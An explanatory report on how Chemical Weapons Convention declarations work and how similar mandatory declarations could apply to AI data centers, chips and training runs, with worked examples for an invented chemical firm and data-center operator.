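# Mandatory declarations of AI computing capacity, training runs, models and customers on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention

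## What the Convention and the compute proposals have in common

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms control treaty with 193 member states. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. They must also destroy any they already have. Ordinary chemical firms must tell their governments what they make, use and trade above certain quantities. The governments pass this information on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of the plants. The formal reports that firms make to governments, and governments to the OPCW, are called declarations.

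Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed that AI developers and the companies behind large data centers should report in a way similar to that required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, under a separate treaty. No such treaty exists. Whether one could work depends partly on how much data centers have in common with chemical plants. They share a fair amount, though there are some awkward differences.

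### Why chemical firms report

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) prohibits purposes rather than substances, because banning the chemicals themselves was impractical. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The UK National Authority (2016), which runs the Convention in Britain, lists industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical work among the peaceful uses. Nobody can tell from a drum of phosgene how its owner intends to use it, so the Convention gives states a way to look for evidence of purpose. According to the *Introduction* by India's National Authority CWC, Article VI requires each member to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes, and to subject the listed chemicals and the plants that handle them to declaration and verification.

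The lists, or schedules, rank chemicals roughly by how close they stand to a weapon, and a residual class catches other plants:

- Schedule 1: warfare agents and their nearest precursors, with little or no use outside weapons.
- Schedule 2: precursors to chemical weapons that also have some industrial use.
- Schedule 3: dual-use chemicals that industry makes in bulk, phosgene among them.
- Other Chemical Production Facilities: plants that make organic chemicals on none of the lists.

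India's National Authority CWC notes that firms mostly have to deal with the last three. Their obligations also depend on quantity. For example, the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) says that a site must submit a declaration if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and that the OPCW may inspect it if it makes more than 200 tonnes.

A treaty binds states, not companies, so each member needs a law that obliges firms to report and an office, which the Convention calls a national authority, to receive the reports. Britain's is in the energy department and draws its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Firms deal with their own government throughout. According to the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance, traders in Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals must supply basic numbers for the national totals, whatever the volume.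 The national authority compiles these totals each year from firms' figures and files them with the OPCW, along with separate declarations for individual plant sites. The OPCW then reviews the filings for accuracy and completeness.

Inspectors check what members declare. Besides routine visits, any member can request a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the other cannot refuse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares this arrangement with four other security agreements and concludes that verification is essential. It mainly contrasts the Chemical Weapons Convention with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to the latter but ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973 to 1991, which came to light only when scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's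 lack of robust verification and its reliance on self-reporting. The case is stronger evidence about the lack of verification than about self-reporting, because members began exchanging annual reports only in 1987, when the programme had already run for most of its life. Inspections do not guarantee compliance either, since Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

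### What there is to count in AI

The closest AI equivalent to a tonne of chemicals is an amount of arithmetic. Developers build and run models on specialised processors called AI chips, thousands of which are housed together in a data center with the power, cooling and cabling they need. The company that runs the data center is its operator. Often a cloud provider sells computing there over the internet to a tenant, who may be in another country. Sometimes one company is the operator, provider and tenant.

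A developer makes a model in a training run, in which chips process a large body of data and gradually adjust the numbers that determine how the model behaves. These numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

Compute is the general word for the processing power that all this takes. The size of a training run is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), while the capacity of hardware is a number of operations per second (FLOP/s). One Nvidia H100, the chip that many proposals use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 per second at 16-bit precision. A multiplication links the two units:

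training run in FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This assumes 50 per cent utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their peak speed in practice, and 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles their speed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 used about 10^25 FLOP. The same sixteen chips would need about twenty years to complete a run of that size.

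A developer who wants a leading model needs a great many chips in one place, or in a few well-connected places, and this is the main argument for making compute the thing to report. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, makes this case. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, require compute, which takes up space and draws power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can count compute and restrict access to it, which they cannot easily do with data or algorithms. Its supply is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

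Larger data centers are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think one with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one a tenth that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Small sites may come to matter more. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will learn to spread a large training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. There is already some evidence for this, as researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across loosely connected machines with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that such work used to need.

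A deeper problem is that compute is only a proxy for danger. Phosgene is inherently dangerous, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP may produce a dangerous model or a harmless one. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same compute every year, so a list of compute thresholds left unchanged for 22 years would be useless. The Convention's list of chemicals went unamended for that long, until 2019, when members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

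### What the proposals borrow

Researchers adopted the Convention's inspections before its declarations. In August 2024, Wasil, Reed and colleagues described ten ways to detect a state training AI models or building data centers in breach of an agreement. They took routine visits and challenge inspections from the OPCW. Inspectors would read the identifiers on the chips and compare them with the state's declared inventory, which the researchers largely take for granted.

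The UN advisers drew parallels with airlines that check passenger lists and banks that identify their customers, but their proposal is close to a declaration. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm that notice before giving the developer access. At first the requirement would apply only to large training runs. The advantage is that two parties with different interests vouch for the same fact. The advisers say clearly that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

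*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, comes closest to the Convention's logic. It uses "declared" to mean self-reported and divides verification into two tasks: checking that the declared uses of compute are what the state claims, and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. The United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001 over the second task, arguing that a cheat could still hide its work in facilities that it had no duty to declare. For AI, the paper proposes six overlapping layers of checks, from features inside the chips to whistleblowers, but many of the technical tools do not yet exist.

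Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about the present. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-center computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The difficulty they see is in proving what a chip has computed. Declarations can also cover the number of chips and their location, which the UN advisers put among the things that states could verify now or soon.

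*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) borrows most explicitly from the Convention. It seeks the means to pause the training of very powerful models worldwide and takes the Convention as one of four precedents. It adapts the annual declarations of the Convention's members into mandatory declarations of data-center infrastructure to a body like the OPCW, alongside a global register of chip production. It also draws a good parallel with the Convention's attention to precursors, since regulators who cannot easily judge the finished product can watch what goes into it. However, the paper describes the declarations only briefly and says little about who would fill in which form.

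Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went on to draft the full text of a treaty. States would put every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Within 120 days they would file a register of these clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number of the chips, and they would update it at least every 90 days. They would also report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The draft's commentary cites the Convention, under which states have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, as a precedent for the duty to declare facilities. The precedent fits badly, because those were weapons plants that their owners declared in order to destroy or convert them. A cloud company that expects to stay in business is more like a plastics maker, whose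 duties under Article VI are much lighter.

None of these schemes is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that it does. The OPCW published a report on AI and chemistry in March 2026, but it has no power to make a private AI company hand over anything, as Sofi (2026) observes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. The AI accord that companies reached in autumn 2026 is voluntary and will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work, according to the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026). New proposals continue to appear, and in November 2026 Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

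### Where the comparison breaks down

**Chips last for years, while industry uses chemicals up.** A chemical firm mostly declares flows, such as the tonnes it made, processed, consumed or sold abroad. Once a factory has turned its phosgene into plastic, nobody needs to track that phosgene any more. A chip keeps working for years and can switch between running a chatbot and training a new model within a day. Last year's production therefore reveals little about what a state can do this year. An inspector needs to know the whole accumulated stock, including the many chips that manufacturers sold before anyone thought of tracking them. Scher and colleagues even count broken and surplus chips as working until someone certifies their destruction. The task is large because factories make millions of AI chips a year and each is easy to carry. However, a chip can bear a serial number, unlike a litre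 of solvent, and an inspector can come back and count the same chips again.

**A customer can use compute without moving it.** When a chemical crosses a border, there is an exporter, an importer and a shipment, and both governments should have a record of it. A developer who rents a data center abroad ships nothing. The UN advisers identify this as a way around any scheme that traces hardware. A state could truthfully declare every chip on its territory while its companies trained their largest models abroad. A register of buildings is therefore not enough, so most of the proposals also call for reports on training runs or on cloud providers' customers. Remote use also has an advantage for regulators, which Scher and colleagues use in their draft. The owner of a small cluster could move it into a monitored data center and keep working on it remotely.

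**Weights are easy to copy.** The amount of a chemical that a plant makes must equal the amount it uses, sells, stores and loses, and a gap is a reason to ask questions. Model weights can't be checked this way, because a thief or a careless employee can copy a declared file without changing the original. Once a developer has published the weights, tracking them is pointless. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released, and concede that no treaty could now stop people from using those. Their draft instead limits further large-scale training of such models, because that still takes chips.

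## How chemical producers and states declare

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), last revised in January 2022, explains how governments should turn their firms' figures into national totals and site declarations, and includes forms for almost every case. The handbook is not binding. It combines the text of the Convention with decisions that members have taken since 1997 to settle many questions, including what counts as an import.

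### Why a state owes two kinds of declaration

States declare national totals, which the OPCW calls aggregate national data. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a state adds up how much the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in a calendar year. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it adds up only production, imports and exports. In both cases, it breaks down imports and exports by partner country. The totals include no company names or individual shipments.

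A site declaration gives the company that operates the site, the address or coordinates, the plants on the site that handle the chemical, and the purpose of the work. Whether a site has to declare depends on what it does with the chemical, and the OPCW distinguishes three activities. Production means forming the chemical through a reaction. Processing means a physical step, such as purifying or diluting it. Consumption means turning it into a different chemical.

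Production, processing and consumption all count for Schedule 2, but only production counts for Schedule 3. A factory could buy 5,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from a domestic supplier, turn all of it into plastic and not have to declare its site under Schedule 3. This is probably because Schedule 3 chemicals are bulk goods with many buyers, and tracking them all would take a lot of work for little gain. Sites that only import or export a Schedule 2 chemical do not have to declare themselves either, although their trade still counts towards the national totals.

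Neither kind of declaration would be enough alone. Inspectors can't tell from national totals which sites to visit, and site declarations miss small producers, traders and countries with no plants. According to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025), only 35 states had Schedule 3 plants to declare, while 124 had traded those chemicals during 2023. Without national totals, the organisation would have no regular figures from about 90 countries that buy or resell the chemicals but do not make them in significant quantities.

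In 2002, members agreed on thresholds for national totals so that states would not have to report a few grammes imported by a laboratory for research. The thresholds are the same quantities as for sites, but they apply to the country as a whole and to each activity separately. If a country exported 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and imported 20, it reports the exports and leaves the imports blank. In the breakdown by partner, it may write "<30" for any country with which it traded less than 30 tonnes.

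Members have never agreed on guidelines for declaring national production of Schedule 3 chemicals. The instructions on the OPCW's form nevertheless tell states to leave the production field blank below 30 tonnes. They cite the 2002 decision, but for Schedule 3 that decision covers only imports and exports.

Members also let each state decide how to collect the numbers. British firms report whatever the volume, and reporting does not in itself expose them to inspection, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) on national totals. In the United States, firms report imports and exports only above certain thresholds, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Several small shipments could total more than 30 tonnes without any of the shippers owing a report, so the American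 totals may be slightly low.

### The thresholds

The table shows how much of a chemical a site must handle in a calendar year before a declaration is due, and how much before the OPCW may inspect the site routinely. In each case, the site must exceed the quantity shown.

| Chemical | Activities that count | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | Production, processing, consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
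| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Production, processing, consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing, consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Discrete organic chemicals on no schedule, added together | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

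Only BZ, an incapacitating agent, has the asterisk. Part A also contains amiton, a nerve agent, and PFIB, a toxic gas that is an unwanted by-product of making fluoropolymers. Part B consists of precursors such as thiodiglycol, which has industrial uses but can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 1 has its own, stricter rules.

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration threshold is always a tenth of the inspection threshold, which leaves a wide band of sites that the OPCW knows about but does not routinely visit. The band is narrower for Schedule 3 chemicals. For a site's total output of unscheduled organic chemicals, the two thresholds are the same.

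A discrete organic chemical is almost any identifiable compound of carbon. The definition excludes carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates, and members decided in 1997 that it also excludes polymers. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, but if a site makes any other chemical in this class, the firm must count the hydrocarbons and explosives too. Compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower threshold because these elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas.

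### What counts as a plant, and what counts as a tonne

A plant site is one or more plants in the same place under one operational control, along with the offices, workshops, laboratories and warehouses they share. A plant is a building or a fairly self-contained area within the site. Each plant contains one or more units, which are the sets of equipment that make or treat a chemical. The OPCW finds that firms often confuse plants with units and recommends counting a building with several sets of equipment as one plant.

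These definitions can decide whether a firm has to declare. The Convention covers sites that "comprise one or more plants" producing more than the threshold, which leaves some doubt about whether the output of several small plants is added together. The UK government does add it together, and gives Schedule 3 producers the example of three plants on one site that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a chemical. The total of 40 tonnes is over the threshold, so the firm must declare and complete a separate record for each plant. If the plants made 10, 5 and 6 tonnes, the firm would not have to declare.

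The rule for unscheduled chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine is less strict, because its 30-tonne threshold applies to each chemical separately. A plant that makes 25 tonnes each of four such chemicals stays below that threshold, although all 100 tonnes count towards the site's general limit of 200 tonnes.

Many chemical processes form an intermediate and use it up moments later, without anyone storing or weighing it. In 2004 member states agreed that this counts as production if the intermediate is stable enough for the firm to have isolated it. Because Schedule 2 firms may not have measured the intermediate, the OPCW lets them declare a calculated amount.

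Firms and states declare the weight of the chemical, excluding its container, to three significant figures. A Schedule 2 site that processed 5.379 tonnes declares 5.38 tonnes, and one that consumed 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution declares 7.80 tonnes. British national totals may be less precise than they look, because the UK government collects the underlying data to only two significant figures.

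Nobody has to declare a mixture containing 30 per cent or less of a chemical in Schedule 3 or part B of Schedule 2. An exporter could therefore ship 1,000 tonnes of a 30 per cent mixture, containing 300 tonnes of the chemical, and have nothing to declare. Above the limit, only the scheduled chemical counts, so an importer of 100 tonnes of a mixture with 40 per cent triethanolamine has imported 40 tonnes. A producer cannot avoid declaring a chemical simply by diluting the final product, at least in Britain, where the limit applies to the highest concentration at any point in the operation.

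The concentration limit for chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 is 1 per cent. A site that handles mixtures with concentrations between 1 and 10 per cent is also exempt from declaring them if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold. Unscheduled organic chemicals have no concentration limit.

An import or export is a physical movement of a chemical between territories under different states' jurisdiction. The importing state names the country that dispatched the chemical, even if it was made elsewhere, and the exporting state names the intended destination. Neither names countries that the shipment only passed through. If a British firm buys German thionyl chloride from a trader's stock in the Netherlands, Britain reports an import from the Netherlands. These rules are meant to make the two states' figures match, but they are voluntary, and the figures often differ.

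Members took more than twelve years after the Convention came into force to agree on all this. They settled the rounding rule and the 30 per cent limit in 2000, the definitions of import and export in 2008, and the 1 per cent limit in December 2009. Chemists had well-established terms for most of these things before the negotiations began. A treaty on computing would have much less to build on when defining a training run or a data center, and its members could expect to argue about the definitions for years after signing it.

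On the Schedule 2 forms, a plant's operator declares how much of the chemical the plant made and how much it could make in a year if it produced nothing else. The OPCW prefers a capacity figure from test runs at maximum output but accepts a theoretical one if there have been no test runs. Producers of Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals do not declare capacity. Data centers would have to declare theirs because chips last for years.

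### The calendar

| Declaration | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | National totals and all declarable sites | Within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for the state |
| Past activities | National totals, Schedule 2 and 3 sites, updated list of other plants | Within 90 days of the end of the year |
| Anticipated activities | Schedule 2 and 3 sites | At least 60 days before the year begins |
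| Additional plans | Schedule 2 and 3 sites | At least 5 days before the activity begins |

The initial declaration is the most demanding. A new member has a month to identify and report on its chemical industry, and for Schedule 2 sites it must give figures for each of the previous three years. It must also declare any site that has made a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946, however small the amount.

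After that, a state's main yearly declaration covers its past activities. The declaration for 2025 was due on 31 March 2026, and 72 states met the deadline, according to the OPCW (2026). States can file through an encrypted system or deliver the declaration on a USB stick or on paper. If a state sends both an electronic file and a printed copy, the printed copy prevails.

The declaration of anticipated activities, due at the beginning of November, helps the OPCW plan its inspections. For a Schedule 2 site, it gives the amount that the operator expects to produce, process or consume, and at least the quarter in which the work will take place. For a Schedule 3 site, it gives the purpose of the production but only a range for the expected amount. States make no forecast for national totals or unscheduled chemicals.

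States must also report additions to their declared plans at least five days ahead, such as when a plant will start making a scheduled chemical above the threshold or a declared plant will add a second scheduled chemical. For Schedule 2, any increase over the forecast amount requires a new declaration, as does work outside the declared period. For Schedule 3, an increase in production requires one only if it moves the site into a higher range. A firm that makes less than it forecast does not have to correct the forecast, since the figures for the past year will show the shortfall.

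The schedules also have different lookback periods. A Schedule 3 site is declarable if it exceeded the threshold in the previous year or is expected to exceed it in the next. For Schedule 2, exceeding it in any of the previous three years is enough. A Schedule 2 site that stops work and ends that year below the threshold therefore files a nil declaration, which states that there is nothing to declare, for that year and each of the next two before it leaves the system. A Schedule 3 site files only one. The longer period is useful because a plant that made a weapons precursor two years ago may still have the equipment and staff to make it again.

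Annual reporting has an unavoidable lag. In the first three months of a year, before the new declarations arrive, the OPCW's latest full record describes the year before last. To work around this, BIS lets American producers of unscheduled organic chemicals send in a form by 14 December if they will not make more than 200 tonnes in 2026. They then avoid a possible inspection in early 2027 based on their 2025 output. Old data about a chemical plant cause little more than a wasted trip for inspectors. The problem would be more serious for data centers, because an operator can install thousands of chips in a few months. This is a good reason for the 90-day updates in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

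### One firm's forty tonnes

Suppose Northmere, an invented British company, made 40 tonnes of the Schedule 3 chemical thionyl chloride in 2025. It exported 32 tonnes to Belgium and 3 to Chile, and sold the other 5 to a British trader.

The OPCW should have heard of these plans in November 2024, since Northmere expected to make more than 30 tonnes. In early 2026 the firm receives a legal notice from the UK National Authority and completes an online form. The UK government's notes take it through five parts:

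- Part A covers the site, including its operator and owner.
- Part B covers the plant that made the chemical.
- In part C, Northmere enters annual production of 40.0 tonnes, ticks "transfer to other sites" as the purpose, and lists its exports to Belgium and Chile.
- Part D is for British suppliers of Schedule 3 chemicals, and Northmere has none.
- In part E, it names the British trader.

Someone with the authority to sign for the company then approves the form. Northmere doesn't have to find out what the trader did with the 5 tonnes, because a sale to a British trader is not a direct export. The trader shipped 4 tonnes to Chile and reports that export separately. This prevents the two firms from counting the same shipment twice.

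The national authority also hears from a small producer that made 12 tonnes for British customers, and from two companies that imported 20 tonnes between them. It adds everything up:

| Firm | Produced (tonnes) | Imported (tonnes) | Exported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northmere | 40 | 0 | 35 (Belgium 32, Chile 3) |
| Trader | 0 | 0 | 4 (Chile) |
| Small producer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two importers | 0 | 20 | 0 |
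| Sum | 52 | 20 | 39 (Belgium 32, Chile 7) |
| Entry on the national form | 52.0 | blank | 39.0 (Belgium 32.0, Chile <30) |

Britain sends the last row to the OPCW in The Hague as part of its aggregate national data. It also files a declaration for Northmere's site, which gives the name, address, plant and chemical. The declaration gives production only as a range, from 30 to 200 tonnes, lists the purpose as transfer to other industry, and omits the exports. Britain files no declaration for the small producer's site because 12 tonnes is below the threshold, so the OPCW sees that output only as an anonymous part of the 52 tonnes.

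The OPCW therefore knows much less than the British government. It can see from the forms that Northmere made a moderate amount of thionyl chloride and passed it on, and that Britain exported 39 tonnes, but not how much of that came from Northmere. Only the national authority has the firm's exact figures and the name of its customer. Inspectors will not make a routine visit to compare the form with the firm's records, because 40 tonnes is well below the 200 tonnes that would allow one.

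Belgium should report an import of 32.0 tonnes from Britain, and the OPCW compares that figure with Britain's. The Belgian factory that turns the thionyl chloride into dyes or drugs does not declare its consumption. If the chemical were in part B of Schedule 2, the factory would have to declare its site after consuming more than one tonne, along with the quantity consumed and the type of product it made.

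If Northmere raises its annual output to 150 tonnes, Britain doesn't have to give advance notice, because the site stays in the same range. Britain would have to declare an increase to 250 tonnes at least five days ahead, and the site would become liable to inspection. If output falls to 25 tonnes and Northmere has no plans to exceed 30 again, Britain no longer has to declare the site. Northmere still supplies its figures, but only for the national totals.

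### The size of the system

At the end of 2024, members had declared 5,502 facilities in 80 states, by the OPCW's count: 28 for Schedule 1, 457 for Schedule 2, 400 for Schedule 3 and 4,617 other chemical production facilities. The number of separate sites is probably somewhat lower, because the total is the sum of the four types and a site with both Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants has to appear under each.

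Of these facilities, 5,072 were above the thresholds for inspection. Half of the Schedule 2 sites were below them, as expected when the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, but only 26 Schedule 3 sites were. Few firms resemble Northmere, since most that make a Schedule 3 chemical in declarable amounts make more than 200 tonnes of it. Even a site above the threshold may not be inspected soon, because inspectors carried out only 200 industry inspections in 2024.

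The other chemical plants make up 84 per cent of the facilities, but states declare the least about them. A state completes a single form for each plant, with the address, broad codes for the types of product, a range for total output and an approximate number of plants at the site. It does not have to name any chemical or declare national totals for this class. If it sends no form for a site already on the list, the OPCW assumes that nothing has changed. These plants are listed because some have equipment that could make scheduled chemicals, and a location and a rough size provide much of the information needed for that purpose. Longer forms cover the 857 facilities in Schedules 2 and 3. The same division could suit data centers, with a short form for most and a long one for the few large enough to train a frontier model.

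## Declaring data centers and their installed capacity

A data center's site declaration, like a chemical plant's, could begin with the site's location and operator. The rest would mostly describe the chips, their network connections and their power supply.

Suppose a cloud provider runs a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100s. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips have a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Each chip draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so the site needs about 140 MW at full load, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. At 50 per cent utilisation, the site could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in under six hours.

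### What the form would ask

Aldermoor's declaration might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Address, and coordinates of each of three buildings |
| Operator | Aldermoor |
| Owner of the buildings | A property fund |
| Owner of the chips | A leasing company |
| Chips | 100,000 Nvidia H100s, serial numbers attached |
| Peak capacity | 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision |
| Network inside the site | Eight chips per server at 900 GB/s per chip; 50 GB/s per chip between servers; all servers on one network |
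| Dedicated links to other sites | None |
| Power supply | 200 MW grid connection, diesel generators for backup |
| Changes since the last report | 12,000 chips added, none removed |

Operators should have most of this on file already, because they need an inventory to insure and repair the chips.

The declaration form covers the network because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Fast connections let 100,000 chips work on one model, while slow ones make them much better suited to running finished models for customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference as a safeguard. For example, an operator could link 128 chips to one another with fast connections but give the group only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the updates that chips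 exchange in training. An operator with such a site would have a good reason to declare its network in detail.

The power supply shows how quickly a site could grow. Aldermoor uses 140 MW of its 200 MW grid connection, so it could power about 43,000 more H100s without getting a new one, which is often the slowest part of an expansion.

### Who declares

The property fund, the leasing company, Aldermoor itself and perhaps an AI developer that rents the chips all have a stake in Aldermoor's site. The national total would include the same chips up to four times if every firm declared them, and would omit them if each firm left the declaration to the others.

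Under the Convention's test of operational control, the duty to declare would fall on Aldermoor, the firm that runs the site. Aldermoor decides how to connect the chips, when to switch them on and when to replace them. The fund and the leasing company own property but do not run it. The developer decides what the chips compute but, like a factory's customer, does not run the site.

Colocation data centers are harder to declare because control is split between the operator and its customers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets the EU's rules on energy reporting, defines them as data centers where customers install and manage their own equipment. The operator sells them space, security, power and cooling. The regulation requires the operator to report, and allows it to gather figures from customers through an anonymous internal system if necessary. This is adequate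 for energy statistics, but a treaty declaration has to name the firm that controls the chips.

The Convention's definitions suggest that each customer running its own chips should declare them as a separate site, even if several customers share a building. The chips correspond to the equipment that makes the chemical, while power and cooling are more like the offices and workshops that plants on a site share. The building's operator should still file a short list of its customers and the power each one uses. Otherwise a building with forty customers, each just below the declaration threshold, would not appear in the system.

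Some contracts would still leave it unclear which firm must declare the chips. A developer may lease every chip in a building for five years and manage the machines with its own engineers, while the provider keeps the keys and does the repairs. A treaty could settle such cases by giving the duty to the firm that can physically remove or reconnect the chips, which is also best placed to count them.

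### Four ways to measure capacity

The simplest measure is the number of chips. An inspector can check it by walking along the racks, but it counts an old chip the same as a new one. The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips and shows what each would provide at a 140 MW site like Aldermoor's. The power figures are estimates based on the maximum draw of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, plus about a tenth for cooling and other overheads.

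| Chip | Peak FLOP/s per chip, 16-bit | Power per chip, with cooling | Chips in 140 MW | Peak FLOP/s of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.31 × 10^15 | 0.9 kW | 156,000 | 0.5 × 10^20 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 × 10^15 | 1.4 kW | 100,000 | 1 × 10^20 |
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 × 10^15 | 2.0 kW | 70,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 |

The site with the fewest chips has the most computing capacity, about three times that of the site with the most chips. A limit on the number of chips would encourage operators to replace old chips with new ones, so capacity would keep rising.

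FLOP/s avoids this problem but depends on the precision of the numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required firms to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second but did not specify a precision. An operator with 50,000 H100s could have counted 16-bit operations and argued that it had only half that capacity, while a strict official could have counted 8-bit operations and found that it met the threshold. Nvidia's data sheet adds another factor of two because its headline figures for the H100 assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Most training runs do not use it. An operator asked only for "peak FLOP/s" could therefore honestly report 1, 2 or 4 × 10^15 for the same chip.

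H100-equivalents are easier to picture but have the same weakness, because someone has to choose the precision at which to compare the chips. A B200 is worth 2.25 H100s at 16 or 8 bits. It can also work with 4-bit numbers, which an H100 cannot do natively, and reaches about 9 × 10^15 operations per second at that precision. If each chip is compared at its fastest precision, a B200 is worth 4.5 H100s. American export rules have partly dealt with the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives the H100 the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

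Arithmetic speed can also be the wrong thing to compare. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under those export rules, and it has only about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed at 16 bits. However, it reads data from memory somewhat faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text. A cluster of H20s could therefore look small in H100-equivalents but serve many users.

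The electricity company can also measure a site's megawatts, but they are the poorest guide to its computing capacity. As the table shows, the same 140 MW can support anything from 0.5 to 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Sites also differ in how much power they use for cooling. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by that of its computers. A draft EU label for data centers gives its top grade to sites with a PUE of 1.15 or less and its bottom grade to those above 1.90, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (Linklaters, 2026). A 140 MW site could therefore have 122 MW of computing equipment with a PUE of 1.15, but less than 74 MW in the bottom grade. That equipment might also consist of disk drives or cryptocurrency miners, with no AI chips.

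The best solution is probably for firms to declare the model and number of their chips and leave the conversion to the international body. The body would publish a table, for everyone to use, of each chip model's speed at each precision. Firms would then not have to decide whether to use a chip's speed with or without sparsity, and if members later changed the measure of capacity, the body could recalculate past totals without asking anyone to file again. Companies such as Google, which design chips for their own data centers, would have to supply any chip specifications they had not published.

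### Chips in storage, on the road and out of order

All members would have to count their chips on the same day. If one state counted on 1 December and another on 31 December, chips shipped between them in the middle of the month could appear in both totals or in neither.

Chips in storage would have to count in full. Under the Convention, a warehouse that only stores a Schedule 3 chemical does not have to be declared, because site declarations for that schedule cover only production. A similar exemption for chips would leave a large gap, since an operator with spare power and space could install several thousand stored chips within weeks. A distributor's warehouse would therefore need its own declaration, listing its location, the chip models and the quantities, but no networking details.

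The sender could keep declaring chips in transit until the buyer confirmed that they had arrived. The form would list them on a separate line with the destination and the date of dispatch. Resale could work the same way. Otherwise, a seller could remove chips from its inventory by inventing a buyer.

Broken chips are a tempting place to hide working ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts them until someone certifies their destruction, which is strict but sensible, because a technician may be able to repair a faulty chip or use it for parts. Aldermoor's next report might then account for its stock as follows:

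| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Last report | 100,000 | 0 |
| Received | 0 | 8,000 |
| Sold, with the buyer's confirmation | 5,000 | 0 |
| Certified as destroyed | 300 | 0 |
| This report | 94,700 | 8,000 |

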